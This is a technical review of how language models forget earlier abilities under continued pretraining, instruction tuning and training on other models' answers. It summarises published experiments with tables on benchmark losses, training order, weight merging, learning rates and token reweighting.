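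After the training, the model answered Chinese prompts in Chinese, which was the main purpose. Its knowledge scores hardly changed, but its answers became repetitive, and it lost most of the gain in truthfulness from chat training. When Li and Lee asked about Mexico City in Chinese, the original chat model replied in English with a numbered list of facts. The retrained model began a sensible answer in Chinese, then wrote three times that the city or country had a rich culture and a long history.

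Some of the repetition may come from the change of language. The original model avoided writing Chinese, which the base model wrote very repetitively, so the retrained model had a harder task. The smaller rise in repetition on English prompts, from 8.0% to 13.7%, is a better estimate of how the training affected the model's existing behavior. The toxicity scores for Chinese are also uncertain, because the researchers used a standard classifier for an English benchmark.

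Freezing parts of the model did not solve the problem. LoRA at a low learning rate limited repetition on Chinese prompts to 24.4%, but the model answered only 28.9% of those prompts in Chinese. At ten times that rate, it answered 90.9% in Chinese but repeated itself more than the fully trained model. In this experiment, the methods that preserved the model's old behavior mostly did so by teaching it less of the new behavior.

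### Which model to train, and in what order

*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) avoided a change of language by training the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on up to 1 billion tokens of recent news articles. In the table, the IFEval score is the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction. The strict GSM8K score requires the final answer in the expected format, while the lenient score accepts other formats.

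| Starting model | News tokens | IFEval | GSM8K, lenient | GSM8K, strict | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 9.1 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 62.1 |
| Base | 1 billion | 9.8 | 47.1 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | None | 35.3 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 63.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 100 million | 29.2 | 69.2 | 65.4 | 66.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | 500 million | 26.8 | 68.1 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 billion | 22.6 | 68.0 | 55.4 | 65.5 |
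| Base, with instruction tuning added back | 1 billion | 37.5 | 73.2 | 49.5 | 67.5 |

The instruction-tuned model got steadily worse at following instructions as it was trained on more news, while its MMLU score rose slightly. On GSM8K, it lost about 20 points under strict scoring but 7 under lenient scoring, so well over half of the strict loss came from the format of its answers.

Jindal and colleagues recommend continuing from the base model and doing the instruction tuning afterwards. To avoid the cost of that second step, they subtracted the original base model's weights from those of the original instruction-tuned model, and added the difference to the base model that had read the news:

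$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{base+news}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The model in the last row of the table followed instructions slightly better than the original instruction-tuned model. Its lenient GSM8K score nearly recovered but its strict score did not, so the shortcut restored the math skill without fully restoring the answer format. The shortcut requires both versions of the original model, and Jindal and colleagues found it less dependable at about 1.5 billion parameters. Their benchmarks contain no questions about the news, so they measure what each training order preserves but not how much each model learned.

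Later work supports the diagnosis. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that fine-tuning instruction-tuned models on new knowledge lowered their IFEval scores by roughly 8 to 15 points. Skills that had improved more in post-training declined more (a correlation of about 0.9), while skills learned in pretraining hardly changed. The paper concludes that fine-tuning pushes a model back toward its pretrained behavior, although skills that had improved more also had more room to decline.

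*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* describes similar behavior in a model after continued pretraining on code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might answer and then add a block of code. Solved examples in the prompt reduced the problem. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* follows the recommended order, with continued pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B first and the Tülu 3 instruction and preference training afterward.

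The evidence on merging weights is mixed. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) trained models on German clinical text and then merged each with its source model. In all eight combinations of model family and size, the merged model matched or exceeded the source model's average on general German tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but not instruction following. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting.

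### Data that combine both forms

A developer can also change the raw text so that it includes some questions and answers. Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, did this for medical abstracts, financial news and court opinions. Their software searches each text for patterns and turns what it finds into exercises:

- The title becomes the answer to a request for a summary.
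- Two sentences joined by "Therefore" become a question about whether the first implies the second.
- A sentence with several technical terms becomes the answer to a request for a sentence containing them.

About two exercises follow each text, and writing them doesn't require a language model. Cheng and colleagues trained the base model LLaMA-7B on the texts and exercises, with and without general instruction data. The table gives average scores on tasks in each subject, without further fine-tuning.

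| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Raw text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Raw text with exercises, and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

Training on raw text lowered the scores in two subjects, by 2.5 points and 1 point, and raised the law score, although Cheng and colleagues describe the harm as drastic. When they fine-tuned the models on each task before testing, the models trained on raw text did better in all three subjects. Those models had therefore learned something from the raw text that they could not yet use from a prompt alone.

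The exercises gave better results than raw text every time. In finance and law, however, general instructions with no text from the subject produced most of the final gain. The combination clearly did better than general instructions alone only in biomedicine.

In *Mix-CPT*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) mixed unchanged raw text with general instruction data stripped of all chat-template markers. A short second stage then taught the model the chat format. According to an earlier version of the paper (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the raw text was about 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, 0.7 billion of mathematics or 1 billion of Python code. The first stage also used 326,000 instruction examples and 64,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The second stage reused only 10,000 of those examples and 5,000 of those pairs.

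To limit forgetting, they added a variant of the KL penalty. At each position where the original model's top choice was wrong, they swapped that token's score with the correct token's score. They then trained the new model to match the original model's predictions with these swaps made, so that it would learn the correct token while keeping the rest of the original distribution.

The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with Python code as the raw text. The averages before and after chat training come from different sets of tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

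| First stage | Code, before chat training | Average, before | Code, after chat training | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 45.9 | 42.0 | 55.9 |
| Raw code | 35.6 | 44.3 | 51.8 | 58.8 |
| Mix-CPT | 42.8 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 58.3 |

Before chat training, raw code seemed to have made the model worse at programming. After ordinary instruction and preference training, the same model scored almost 10 points higher on programming than a model trained without the extra code. This result supports the recommended order more directly than the news experiment does, and it means that testing a model between the raw code and chat training stages can be badly misleading.

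Mix-CPT's advantage was large before chat training but small afterwards. Its overall average after chat training was slightly below the conventional order's for code and slightly above it for mathematics. With Qwen2-7B, it was ahead by 1.2 to 1.8 points in all three subjects. Wikipedia text improved Llama 3's score on factual questions only before chat training, from 53.8 to 54.2 on its own and to 55.5 with Mix-CPT. After chat training, the score was 33.7 with no extra text, 28.3 with the conventional order and 33.2 with Mix-CPT.

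*IKnow* (2025) turns raw text into training tasks written as requests and responses, to protect instruction following during continued pretraining. It reports promising gains in question answering, but only for models of up to 3 billion parameters. The experiments also trained and tested on the same full test dataset, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work on new text.

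## Training on another model's chat answers

Developers often use one language model to write the answers in another's instruction data. In experiments from 2026, training on such answers to everyday requests made some models much worse at long mathematics problems. A little further training on the model's own earlier answers usually restored most of the score, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the ability. The results also show that the source of the answers matters as well as their form.

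### Long problems suffered most

The researchers used LoRA to train a student model on a teacher model's answers to general requests from Alpaca, and repeated this for many student-teacher pairs. The students included Qwen models of 4 to 235 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The students then answered 200 problems each from IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems. They mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but on the two mathematics tests some did much worse and others hardly changed, depending on the pair. Within MATH-500, scores fell most on the harder problems. An MMLU answer is a single token, while a hard mathematics problem takes a long chain of steps. Alpaca contains some simple mathematics, but removing it made no difference, so the students were not just copying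 bad solutions.

In *InstructReplay*, by contrast, IFEval scores collapsed too in models trained on short factual answers. Asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one of these models wrote a single sentence with a capital letter. Training on Alpaca probably preserved instruction following because any teacher usually answers Alpaca requests with an ordinary chat reply.

None of the student models in the Alpaca experiments was trained on pretraining text such as web pages, so the results do not show whether that would have done less damage.

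### A weaker teacher, surprising text or noise

Qwen students got worse even after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so imitating a less capable teacher probably doesn't fully explain the damage. A line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally good. Weaker teachers did tend to cause more damage, although much of that trend came from the Llama models.

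Another possibility is that the student has to make large, erratic changes to fit text to which it assigns low probability. But the student's perplexity on the teacher's answers only weakly predicted the loss. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat answers, yet did much less harm.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) had several models rewrite the same answers and trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored about 73% before training, 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites or those of a larger Qwen model, and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. The more surprising the rewrites were to Qwen3.5-4B, the more its score fell. Scores on MMLU and a set of mathematics problems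 did not clearly differ by rewriting model.

The two findings are compatible. In prose, a style the student never uses will also be surprising, so the two causes are hard to separate. They are easier to separate with number lists, which are surprising but contain no reasoning to imitate.

A third explanation is that training on another model's answers adds something like random noise to the weights, which would harm the student everywhere. To test this, the researchers trained students on a mixture in which half the examples had "mode A" in the system prompt and the student's own answers, and the other half had "mode B" and the teacher's answers. In testing, mathematics scores fell only in mode B, whereas random damage would have lowered them in both modes. Training on the student's own answers may have repaired some general damage in mode A, but the result still shows that the same weights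 could produce both good and bad performance.

### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers favor a fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it uses poorly. Each model learns to solve problems with its own phrases, notation, order of steps and checks. Qwen models, for example, lay out mathematics with formatted headings and formulas, and often do the same in chat. They stopped using this layout after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely uses it.

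The best evidence that most of the students' ability survived training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers is how easily they recovered. The researchers briefly trained them on the students' own chat answers, written before the damage, and this usually restored the original performance quickly. Those chat answers had nothing to do with the test problems, and a small set of them could hardly have retaught olympiad mathematics.

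Starting a damaged Qwen model's reply with words from its original answer also helped. These openings might have helped only by revealing part of the solution, so the researchers also gave them to Llama models. The Llama models improved much more slowly, which suggests that the openings also returned Qwen to a familiar style.

The researchers also tested two changes to the training. Some Qwen3 models can answer with or without a separate stretch of reasoning. When the researchers trained two of them on answers alone and turned reasoning back on for the tests, the models kept more of their ability. The second change added sample answers from the teacher to the training prompts, so that the student had less need to learn the teacher's style. When tested without those samples, Qwen-235B and DeepSeek showed less damage than after ordinary training, but Llama-70B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen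 benefited less. Sample answers from a different model never helped.

An unusual style is not always harmful, though, since models trained on their own answers written in a pirate's voice lost little or nothing, except on IFEval. Pirate talk changes the vocabulary but probably not the order of steps or the checks. So the explanation, if right, must be more about how a model works through a problem, which is harder to measure, than about its tone.

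Full fine-tuning also produced exceptions. Qwen models behaved much as they had with LoRA, and their own answers restored all of their performance. Llama-70B got worse in both mode A and mode B, and its own answers recovered only part of the loss. The researchers suggest that it could not easily distinguish its own answers from those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but this does not explain why the problem appeared only with full fine-tuning.

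### Lost and unexpressed ability

An ability is unexpressed rather than lost if the model still has it but does not use it in its normal replies. A different prompt, or brief training on unrelated material, can then make the model use it again.

The researchers also let a damaged Qwen model try each olympiad problem up to 64 times, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The gap between it and the original model narrowed but did not close. The damaged model may have lost some of its ability, or its correct answers to some problems may have become too rare to appear in 64 attempts.

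In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers that Claude Opus had written from the viewpoint of a particular philosophy. The table gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond. They did not measure all the models in the same session, so small differences mean little.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Claude's answers | 48% |
| Claude's answers, without loss on the 5% of tokens most surprising to Qwen | 63% |
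| Qwen's own answers from the same viewpoint | 61% |
| Claude's answers mixed with about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to general requests | 69% |

Much of the drop in accuracy came from replies that never reached a final answer. After full fine-tuning on Claude's answers, the model gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original model. Allowing longer replies would not have helped, because the replies that reached an answer did so early. The trained models were also less accurate than the original on the questions they finished.

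Adding general requests did not by itself prevent the drop in accuracy. When the answers to those requests came from Claude Sonnet instead of Qwen, accuracy was only 39%, although this was a single run. Adding Qwen's answers after the main training, instead of mixing them in from the start, brought accuracy back to 71% but also undid much of what the model had learned from Claude's answers. The general requests contained little that could teach hard science, so this recovery is further evidence that the model had ability it was not expressing.

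Reinforcement learning is a less clear test, because it can teach new skills as well as bring back old ones. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning restored nearly all of the performance of models trained on faulty solutions to school mathematics problems, regardless of how many were faulty. In the Alpaca experiments, it worked for some student models but not others. Longer fine-tuning sometimes reverses a loss too. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* describes models whose scores outside the training subject fell at first, then rose above their starting level, so a test early in training can be misleading.

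### Combining the teacher's knowledge with the student's style

If style causes the damage, a developer could keep the teacher's ideas and let the student supply the connecting words. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, did this for programming problems, with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student. The two models take turns writing each answer:

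1. The student starts, typically with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see".
2. The current writer produces up to 20 tokens.
3. A small classifier finds where the text changes from style to substance, or the reverse, and deletes everything after that point.
4. The other model continues from there.
5. When the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on differently written answers to the same 80,000 problems. The first two tests in the table are programming contests, and the others cover science and mathematics.

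| Author of the training answers | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.4 | 18.8 | 60.2 | 69.2 |
| Teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 | 55.8 | 66.5 |
| Student, best of five chosen by the teacher | 26.1 | 18.3 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.3 | 14.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| Teacher and student in turns | 36.7 | 25.4 | 59.3 | 70.1 |

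Training on the teacher's answers more than halved the student's OJBench score, although the teacher is the better programmer. Training on the jointly written answers raised the score, even though the teacher wrote up to 78% of their tokens. Style may not be the only reason for the improvement. Under a 40,000-token limit, the joint answers also solved more problems than the teacher's own, partly because they tended to finish sooner. The tests used the same limit, so learning to finish sooner would also have raised the student's scores.

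The fourth row shows that training a model on its own words can still harm it. In that case, the student could see the teacher's answer while it wrote, so it may have learned shortcuts that do not work when it has no answer to look at.

The effect also depends on the starting model. Training on the teacher's answers improved the base version of Qwen3-8B, though it still performed well below the finished version. A base model has less of a trained reasoning style to disrupt.

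### When a model's own answers are enough

In the factual training in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuning on the original answers lowered scores on five general benchmarks by an average of 28.1 points. When each model reworded the answers first, the average loss was 11.5 points, but the models learned slightly fewer new facts. Replaying the models' own answers to general requests preserved the benchmark scores better than either rewording or replaying the dataset's answers to the same requests. Length does not explain the advantage over the dataset's answers, because replaying those kept mathematics solutions at their original length but still lowered the MATH-500 score.

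In *InstructReplay*, replayed answers worked better than text generated from an empty prompt, but Bansal and Sanghavi found the opposite with a base model and a reasoning model.

A model's own answers work less well when they are the only training data and soon go out of date. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) had Llama and Qwen models answer questions from a new task, then trained them on their correct answers for two epochs. This still caused considerable forgetting. When the models wrote fresh answers at the start of each epoch, they learned the task at least as well as from a stronger model's answers and forgot little or nothing. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout, also caused little forgetting. The fixed answers may have caused more forgetting because they stopped matching what the model would write as soon as training changed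 it.

In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the latest version of the model to answer questions from earlier tasks and replayed only the high-scoring answers. They credit the benefit mainly to the model having written the answers itself. But replaying its low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying the original data, so answer quality matters too.

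Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue more generally in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's predictions on the new task. On this view, training on another model's answers causes forgetting because it shifts those predictions further. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the relation between the size of the shift and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

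The learning rate may explain some of the damage, as in the Llama 2 experiments. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general ability. In *Retaining by Doing*, however, a smaller learning rate also reduced learning, even with more epochs.

### Copied wording and false facts

Earlier work had found that models copy more than the format of their training answers. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) trained base models on several instruction datasets and compared each token of their replies with what the base model would have predicted. The tokens differed mainly at the start of sentences with LoRA, but throughout the reply with full fine-tuning.

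Some of the copied wording was false in the new answers. When asked about the longest and shortest words in English, one model reused wording from training answers about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human experts linked 87% of 1,000 sampled false phrases to related training examples after full fine-tuning, compared with 13.9% of 500 after LoRA. The experts judged these links by reading, and nobody retrained the model without the examples to see whether the errors disappeared. The comparison also favors LoRA, because Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, and LoRA may have learned little at that rate.

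The models also copied the length of their training answers. After training on LIMA's long, expert replies, a model would begin correctly and then invent details to fill out its answer. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers and trained again, the replies became more accurate and helpful but less detailed. LIMA and the other dataset behind the 87% figure are largely human-written, so training answers that don't match what a model knows can cause errors even when no other model wrote those answers.

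## How much ordinary instruction tuning makes models forget

Most of the large losses in the earlier experiments followed training on narrow data, often with many passes or a high learning rate. Companies that release general-purpose models usually tune them on broad instruction data, and those models forget much less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* compares nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of further training. Instruction tuning of the general Qwen2.5 models changed 7% to 9% of their test answers from right to wrong, and slightly more from wrong to right.

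### Counting the answers that changed

A benchmark average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-choice questions before and after training:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 580 | 120 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The score is 70% both times, but the model now fails 120 questions it used to answer correctly. The 120 newly correct answers don't help someone who relied on the ones it lost. The researchers therefore count changes question by question. They define forgetting as the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right.

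Some of these changes come from guessing. The researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k choices at random. If F is the raw share of answers that went from right to wrong, and a and b are the accuracies before and after training, the corrected forgetting is

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b),\; 0\right)$$

The fraction estimates how many answers were lucky guesses before training. In the example it is 0.3/3, or 100 of the 1,000 questions. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives 3%, so the estimate of forgetting falls from 12% to 9%. The model knew an estimated 600 answers at the start, so it lost 15% of them.

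The correction is probably too small. It applies the overall error rate of 30% to lucky guesses, but a model that still doesn't know an answer and guesses again will be wrong 75% of the time. In the example, a model whose knowledge had not changed could get 75 of its earlier lucky guesses wrong, and the formula would remove only 30 of those errors.

Other evidence suggests that the resulting error is modest. The researchers ran every test at least three times, and a stricter measure that counts only answers that agree between runs gave similar results. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that seems to have changed very little in its last stage of training, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains. These figures give a rough estimate of the noise, although a weaker model would guess more often.

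### Results by model size

The researchers ran about 100 small tests on the models. The table gives corrected forgetting and gains, in that order, as percentages of all questions.

| Further training | 3 billion parameters | 7 or 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code, Qwen2.5 | 6.8 / 5.1 | 7.6 / 6.2 | 8.0 / 4.2 | 6.4 / 5.1 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics, Qwen2.5 | – | 12.9 / 6.3 | – | – |
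| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder | 13.0 / 7.4 | 10.9 / 9.3 | 8.9 / 8.6 | 8.4 / 7.6 |
| Instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 | – | 10.8 / 11.4 | – | – |

The researchers call forgetting below 10% low and forgetting between 10% and 20% moderate. At every size, the general Qwen2.5 models gained more from instruction tuning than they lost. The code models, which had already had continued pretraining, lost more than they gained, especially the smallest. Larger models forgot less during instruction tuning, but size had no consistent effect on forgetting during continued pretraining on code.

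When applied to the same Qwen2.5 models, instruction tuning caused at most 1.7 points more forgetting than continued pretraining on code, and the two were equal at 14 billion parameters. Continued pretraining on mathematics caused more forgetting than either. These results do not support a general rule that instruction data causes more forgetting than raw text.

### Which abilities fell most

The next table breaks down the results for Qwen2.5-7B by subject, again with forgetting before gains.

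| Subject | Continued pretraining on code | Continued pretraining on mathematics | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 9.0 / 13.8 | 13.6 / 12.7 | 5.4 / 17.5 |
| Culture | 10.9 / 10.0 | 17.8 / 6.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 |
| Logic | 9.5 / 9.7 | 9.8 / 11.9 | 8.4 / 14.6 |
| Knowledge | 6.0 / 5.4 | 9.8 / 9.9 | 15.0 / 7.5 |
| Language | 8.4 / 7.6 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 9.2 / 8.3 |
| Liberal arts | 7.0 / 2.2 | 20.0 / 1.6 | 6.6 / 5.7 |
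| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.4 / 3.2 | 7.5 / 4.3 | 4.2 / 19.0 |
| Mathematics, written answers | 7.1 / 4.9 | 7.0 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 18.7 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 / 2.8 | 14.4 / 3.2 | 5.4 / 11.9 |

Instruction tuning caused the largest losses in culture and knowledge and the largest gains in mathematics. The losses in culture and knowledge did not shrink steadily with model size. Forgetting in knowledge was 6.8% at 3 billion parameters, peaked at 23.4% at 14 billion, and was 15.3% at 32 billion, while forgetting in logic fell from 10.9% at 3 billion to 4.6% at 32 billion.

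These two categories cover less than their names suggest. Culture has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. Knowledge includes counting objects and reading comprehension as well as general facts. Most of MMLU's factual subjects fall under liberal arts or science and technology, where instruction tuning caused much less forgetting.

The prompts also differed. Those for base models included solved examples, while those for instruction-tuned models instead included an instruction to reason step by step. This difference could explain some of the gains in mathematics and perhaps some of the losses elsewhere. In the base-model results, continued pretraining on mathematics appears to have made Qwen2.5-7B worse at the subject. This is hard to believe, so the tests probably failed to bring out some of the resulting model's mathematical ability.

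Fine-tuning on more instruction data can also hurt factual recall. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues tested how well five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models answered questions from memory. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples scored up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on 240.

When a model already follows instructions, later training often weakens that skill the most. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on Galician lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 25.1 points, compared with 10 to 12 points on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU. With LoRA, its IFEval score fell by 45.6 points and its MMLU score by only 2.1.

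There is less evidence on preference training. InstructGPT's performance fell most on reading comprehension and translation during reinforcement learning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites experiments by Fernando and colleagues in which instruction tuning followed by preference training lowered MMLU scores by about 2%.

### Why experiments on one subject show more forgetting

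The breadth of instruction data can make a large difference to how much a model forgets. OpenMath2 was trained on a large set of mathematics instructions, while Meta's model was tuned on general instructions. Their identical scores before training suggest that both started from Llama 3.1 8B. OpenMath2 showed 28.8% forgetting and 4.2% gains, compared with 10.8% and 11.4% for Meta's model. In science and technology, forgetting was 24.8% for OpenMath2 and 5.9% for Meta's model.

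The comparison is not controlled, because the amount of data and the training methods also differed. But it agrees with the Llama 2 results for a broad mixture of instructions.

Narrow training can also cause format specialization. When the answer choices were numbers, some models trained on code gave the number instead of its letter. Others put the answer inside a Python program. Using another language model to find these answers corrected some extreme results but didn't change the overall trends.

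Repeating the training data probably widens the gap as well. The s1.1 and LIMO models were trained for only a few passes over small sets of reasoning examples, compared with up to 16 passes in the Llama 2 experiments. Their forgetting at 32 billion parameters was between 2.6% and 3.9%. The survey did not vary the number of passes separately, so these results do not isolate the effect of repetition.

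The tests also differ. The Llama 2 experiments measured forgetting by the average score on three benchmarks, where gains offset losses. By that measure, instruction tuning would have caused no forgetting in the general Qwen2.5 models. This makes the larger falls in the Llama 2 averages even more striking, because the share of answers that changed from right to wrong must have been at least as large as the fall.

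How far the weights move does not explain why some of these models forget more than others. The total weight change was 87% of the size of the original weights for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which showed 7.6% forgetting, but only 1.8% for the reasoning model OpenThinker-7B, which showed 12.6%. A model can apparently change a great deal and still keep its abilities, perhaps because its new data keeps exercising them. The distance did matter for merging, which failed for Qwen2.5-Coder but worked moderately well for OpenThinker.

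The researchers also found no systematic difference in forgetting between reasoning models trained on written solutions and those trained with reinforcement learning. In more controlled experiments, Chen, Razin and colleagues had found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. The released models differ in many other ways, which could easily hide such an effect.

### A lower learning rate

Developers can often limit forgetting, even with narrow data, by taking smaller training steps. Lin and colleagues tested this on two datasets. MedCalc has about 10,000 training examples in which a model reads a patient note and works out a medical score, and ESCI has 49,000 examples about whether a product matches a shopper's search. The researchers measured general ability as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval.

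The table gives the MedCalc results, averaged over Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. Each cell shows medical accuracy, then general ability, both out of 100.

| Method | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 53.4 / 69.2 | 55.8 / 38.1 |
| TALR (lower weight for difficult tokens) | 50.1 / 71.7 | 54.2 / 50.2 |
| Averaging the old and new weights | 19.8 / 72.7 | 40.1 / 64.4 |
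| LoRA | 18.1 / 49.0 | 26.6 / 48.3 |

With standard fine-tuning, the lower learning rate reduced medical accuracy by 2.4 points and preserved 31 points of general ability. The effect on medical accuracy varied between models, with Qwen2.5-3B losing about 5 points and Gemma improving slightly. Lin and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its medical score, so they did not favor checkpoints that had kept more general ability.

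The comparison provides little evidence about LoRA because both learning rates are very low for it. Gemma with LoRA also had the same general score, 12.4, at both rates, which suggests a fault in the training or testing.

The tradeoff was less favorable in the Galician experiment in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. A low learning rate reduced Qwen3-4B's average drop on the four general tests from 14.3 points to 0.7, but its win rate against the original model in Galician, with ties counted, fell from 89.0% to 77.5%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the low rate gave up about 30% of the gain. On another model, it reduced the general drop from 8.5 points to 1.8 and lowered the win rate only from 97.0% to 94.0%. A low rate may sacrifice more of the gain when a model has a lot to learn.

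### Why smaller steps can help

Lin and colleagues explain the result with an upper limit on forgetting. Suppose that fine-tuning must lower the loss on the new task by a fixed amount Δ. Under their assumptions, the loss on general text then rises by no more than

$$\Delta L_{\text{general}} \le k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

Here λ is the size of each step in the model's predictions, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. The first term is the conflict between the new task and the old text that remains however small the steps are, and the second term shrinks with the step size.

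Smaller steps reduce the total error because the error from each step grows with the square of its size. Halving the step size means taking about twice as many steps to reach the same goal, but each one causes a quarter of the error, so the total roughly halves. This argument puts an upper limit on forgetting, but it can't be used to predict how much will occur or to choose the best learning rate.

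According to a related result, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of difficult tokens, those the model gives a low probability, per training example. With a quarter as many difficult tokens, a developer could safely take steps twice as large. This fits the ESCI experiments, where the higher learning rate worked about as well as the lower one when the training answers contained only a label, but worse when they also contained reasoning.

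### Giving difficult tokens less weight

The same analysis led Lin and colleagues to TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting). It multiplies the loss on each answer token by

$$w = p^{1/\tau}$$

where p is the probability that the model currently gives the token. The software sets τ from the typical token loss in each batch, and a minimum weight keeps every token in training. If τ is 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, while one with probability 0.1 has a weight of 0.01. The difficult token has little influence at first. If training on other tokens raises its probability to 0.5, its weight rises to 0.25, so the model gradually learns more from it.

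Most tokens in the MedCalc answers were easy to predict from the start, even for models that did badly on the task. The difficult tokens included medical facts, such as a conversion factor between drug doses, and wording the model would not have chosen. TALR reduces the influence of both, which protects the model from unfamiliar wording but can also slow the learning of new facts. This may be why TALR lowered medical accuracy in the table.

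At the higher learning rate, TALR preserved 12 more points of general ability than standard fine-tuning, but its medical accuracy was 1.7 points lower. Simply lowering the rate worked better. It preserved 19 more points of general ability than TALR did at the higher rate, and medical accuracy was less than a point lower. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend trying a low rate first. TALR had no advantage over a low rate in the Galician experiment either. Its win rate on Qwen3-4B was the same, and it lost slightly more general ability.

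*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to a smaller group of tokens, those where the model confidently predicts something other than the training answer. Low probability alone does not identify these tokens, because a model also gives low probabilities when many continuations are plausible. The method therefore uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and reduces the loss where entropy is low. Leaving out tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability greatly reduced the damage to general ability, which supports this explanation.

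### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

How much a model forgets also depends on how much pretraining it has had. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning on a set of conversations from Anthropic, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It was also up to 3% worse at following instructions, as measured by AlpacaEval. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on half as many tokens.

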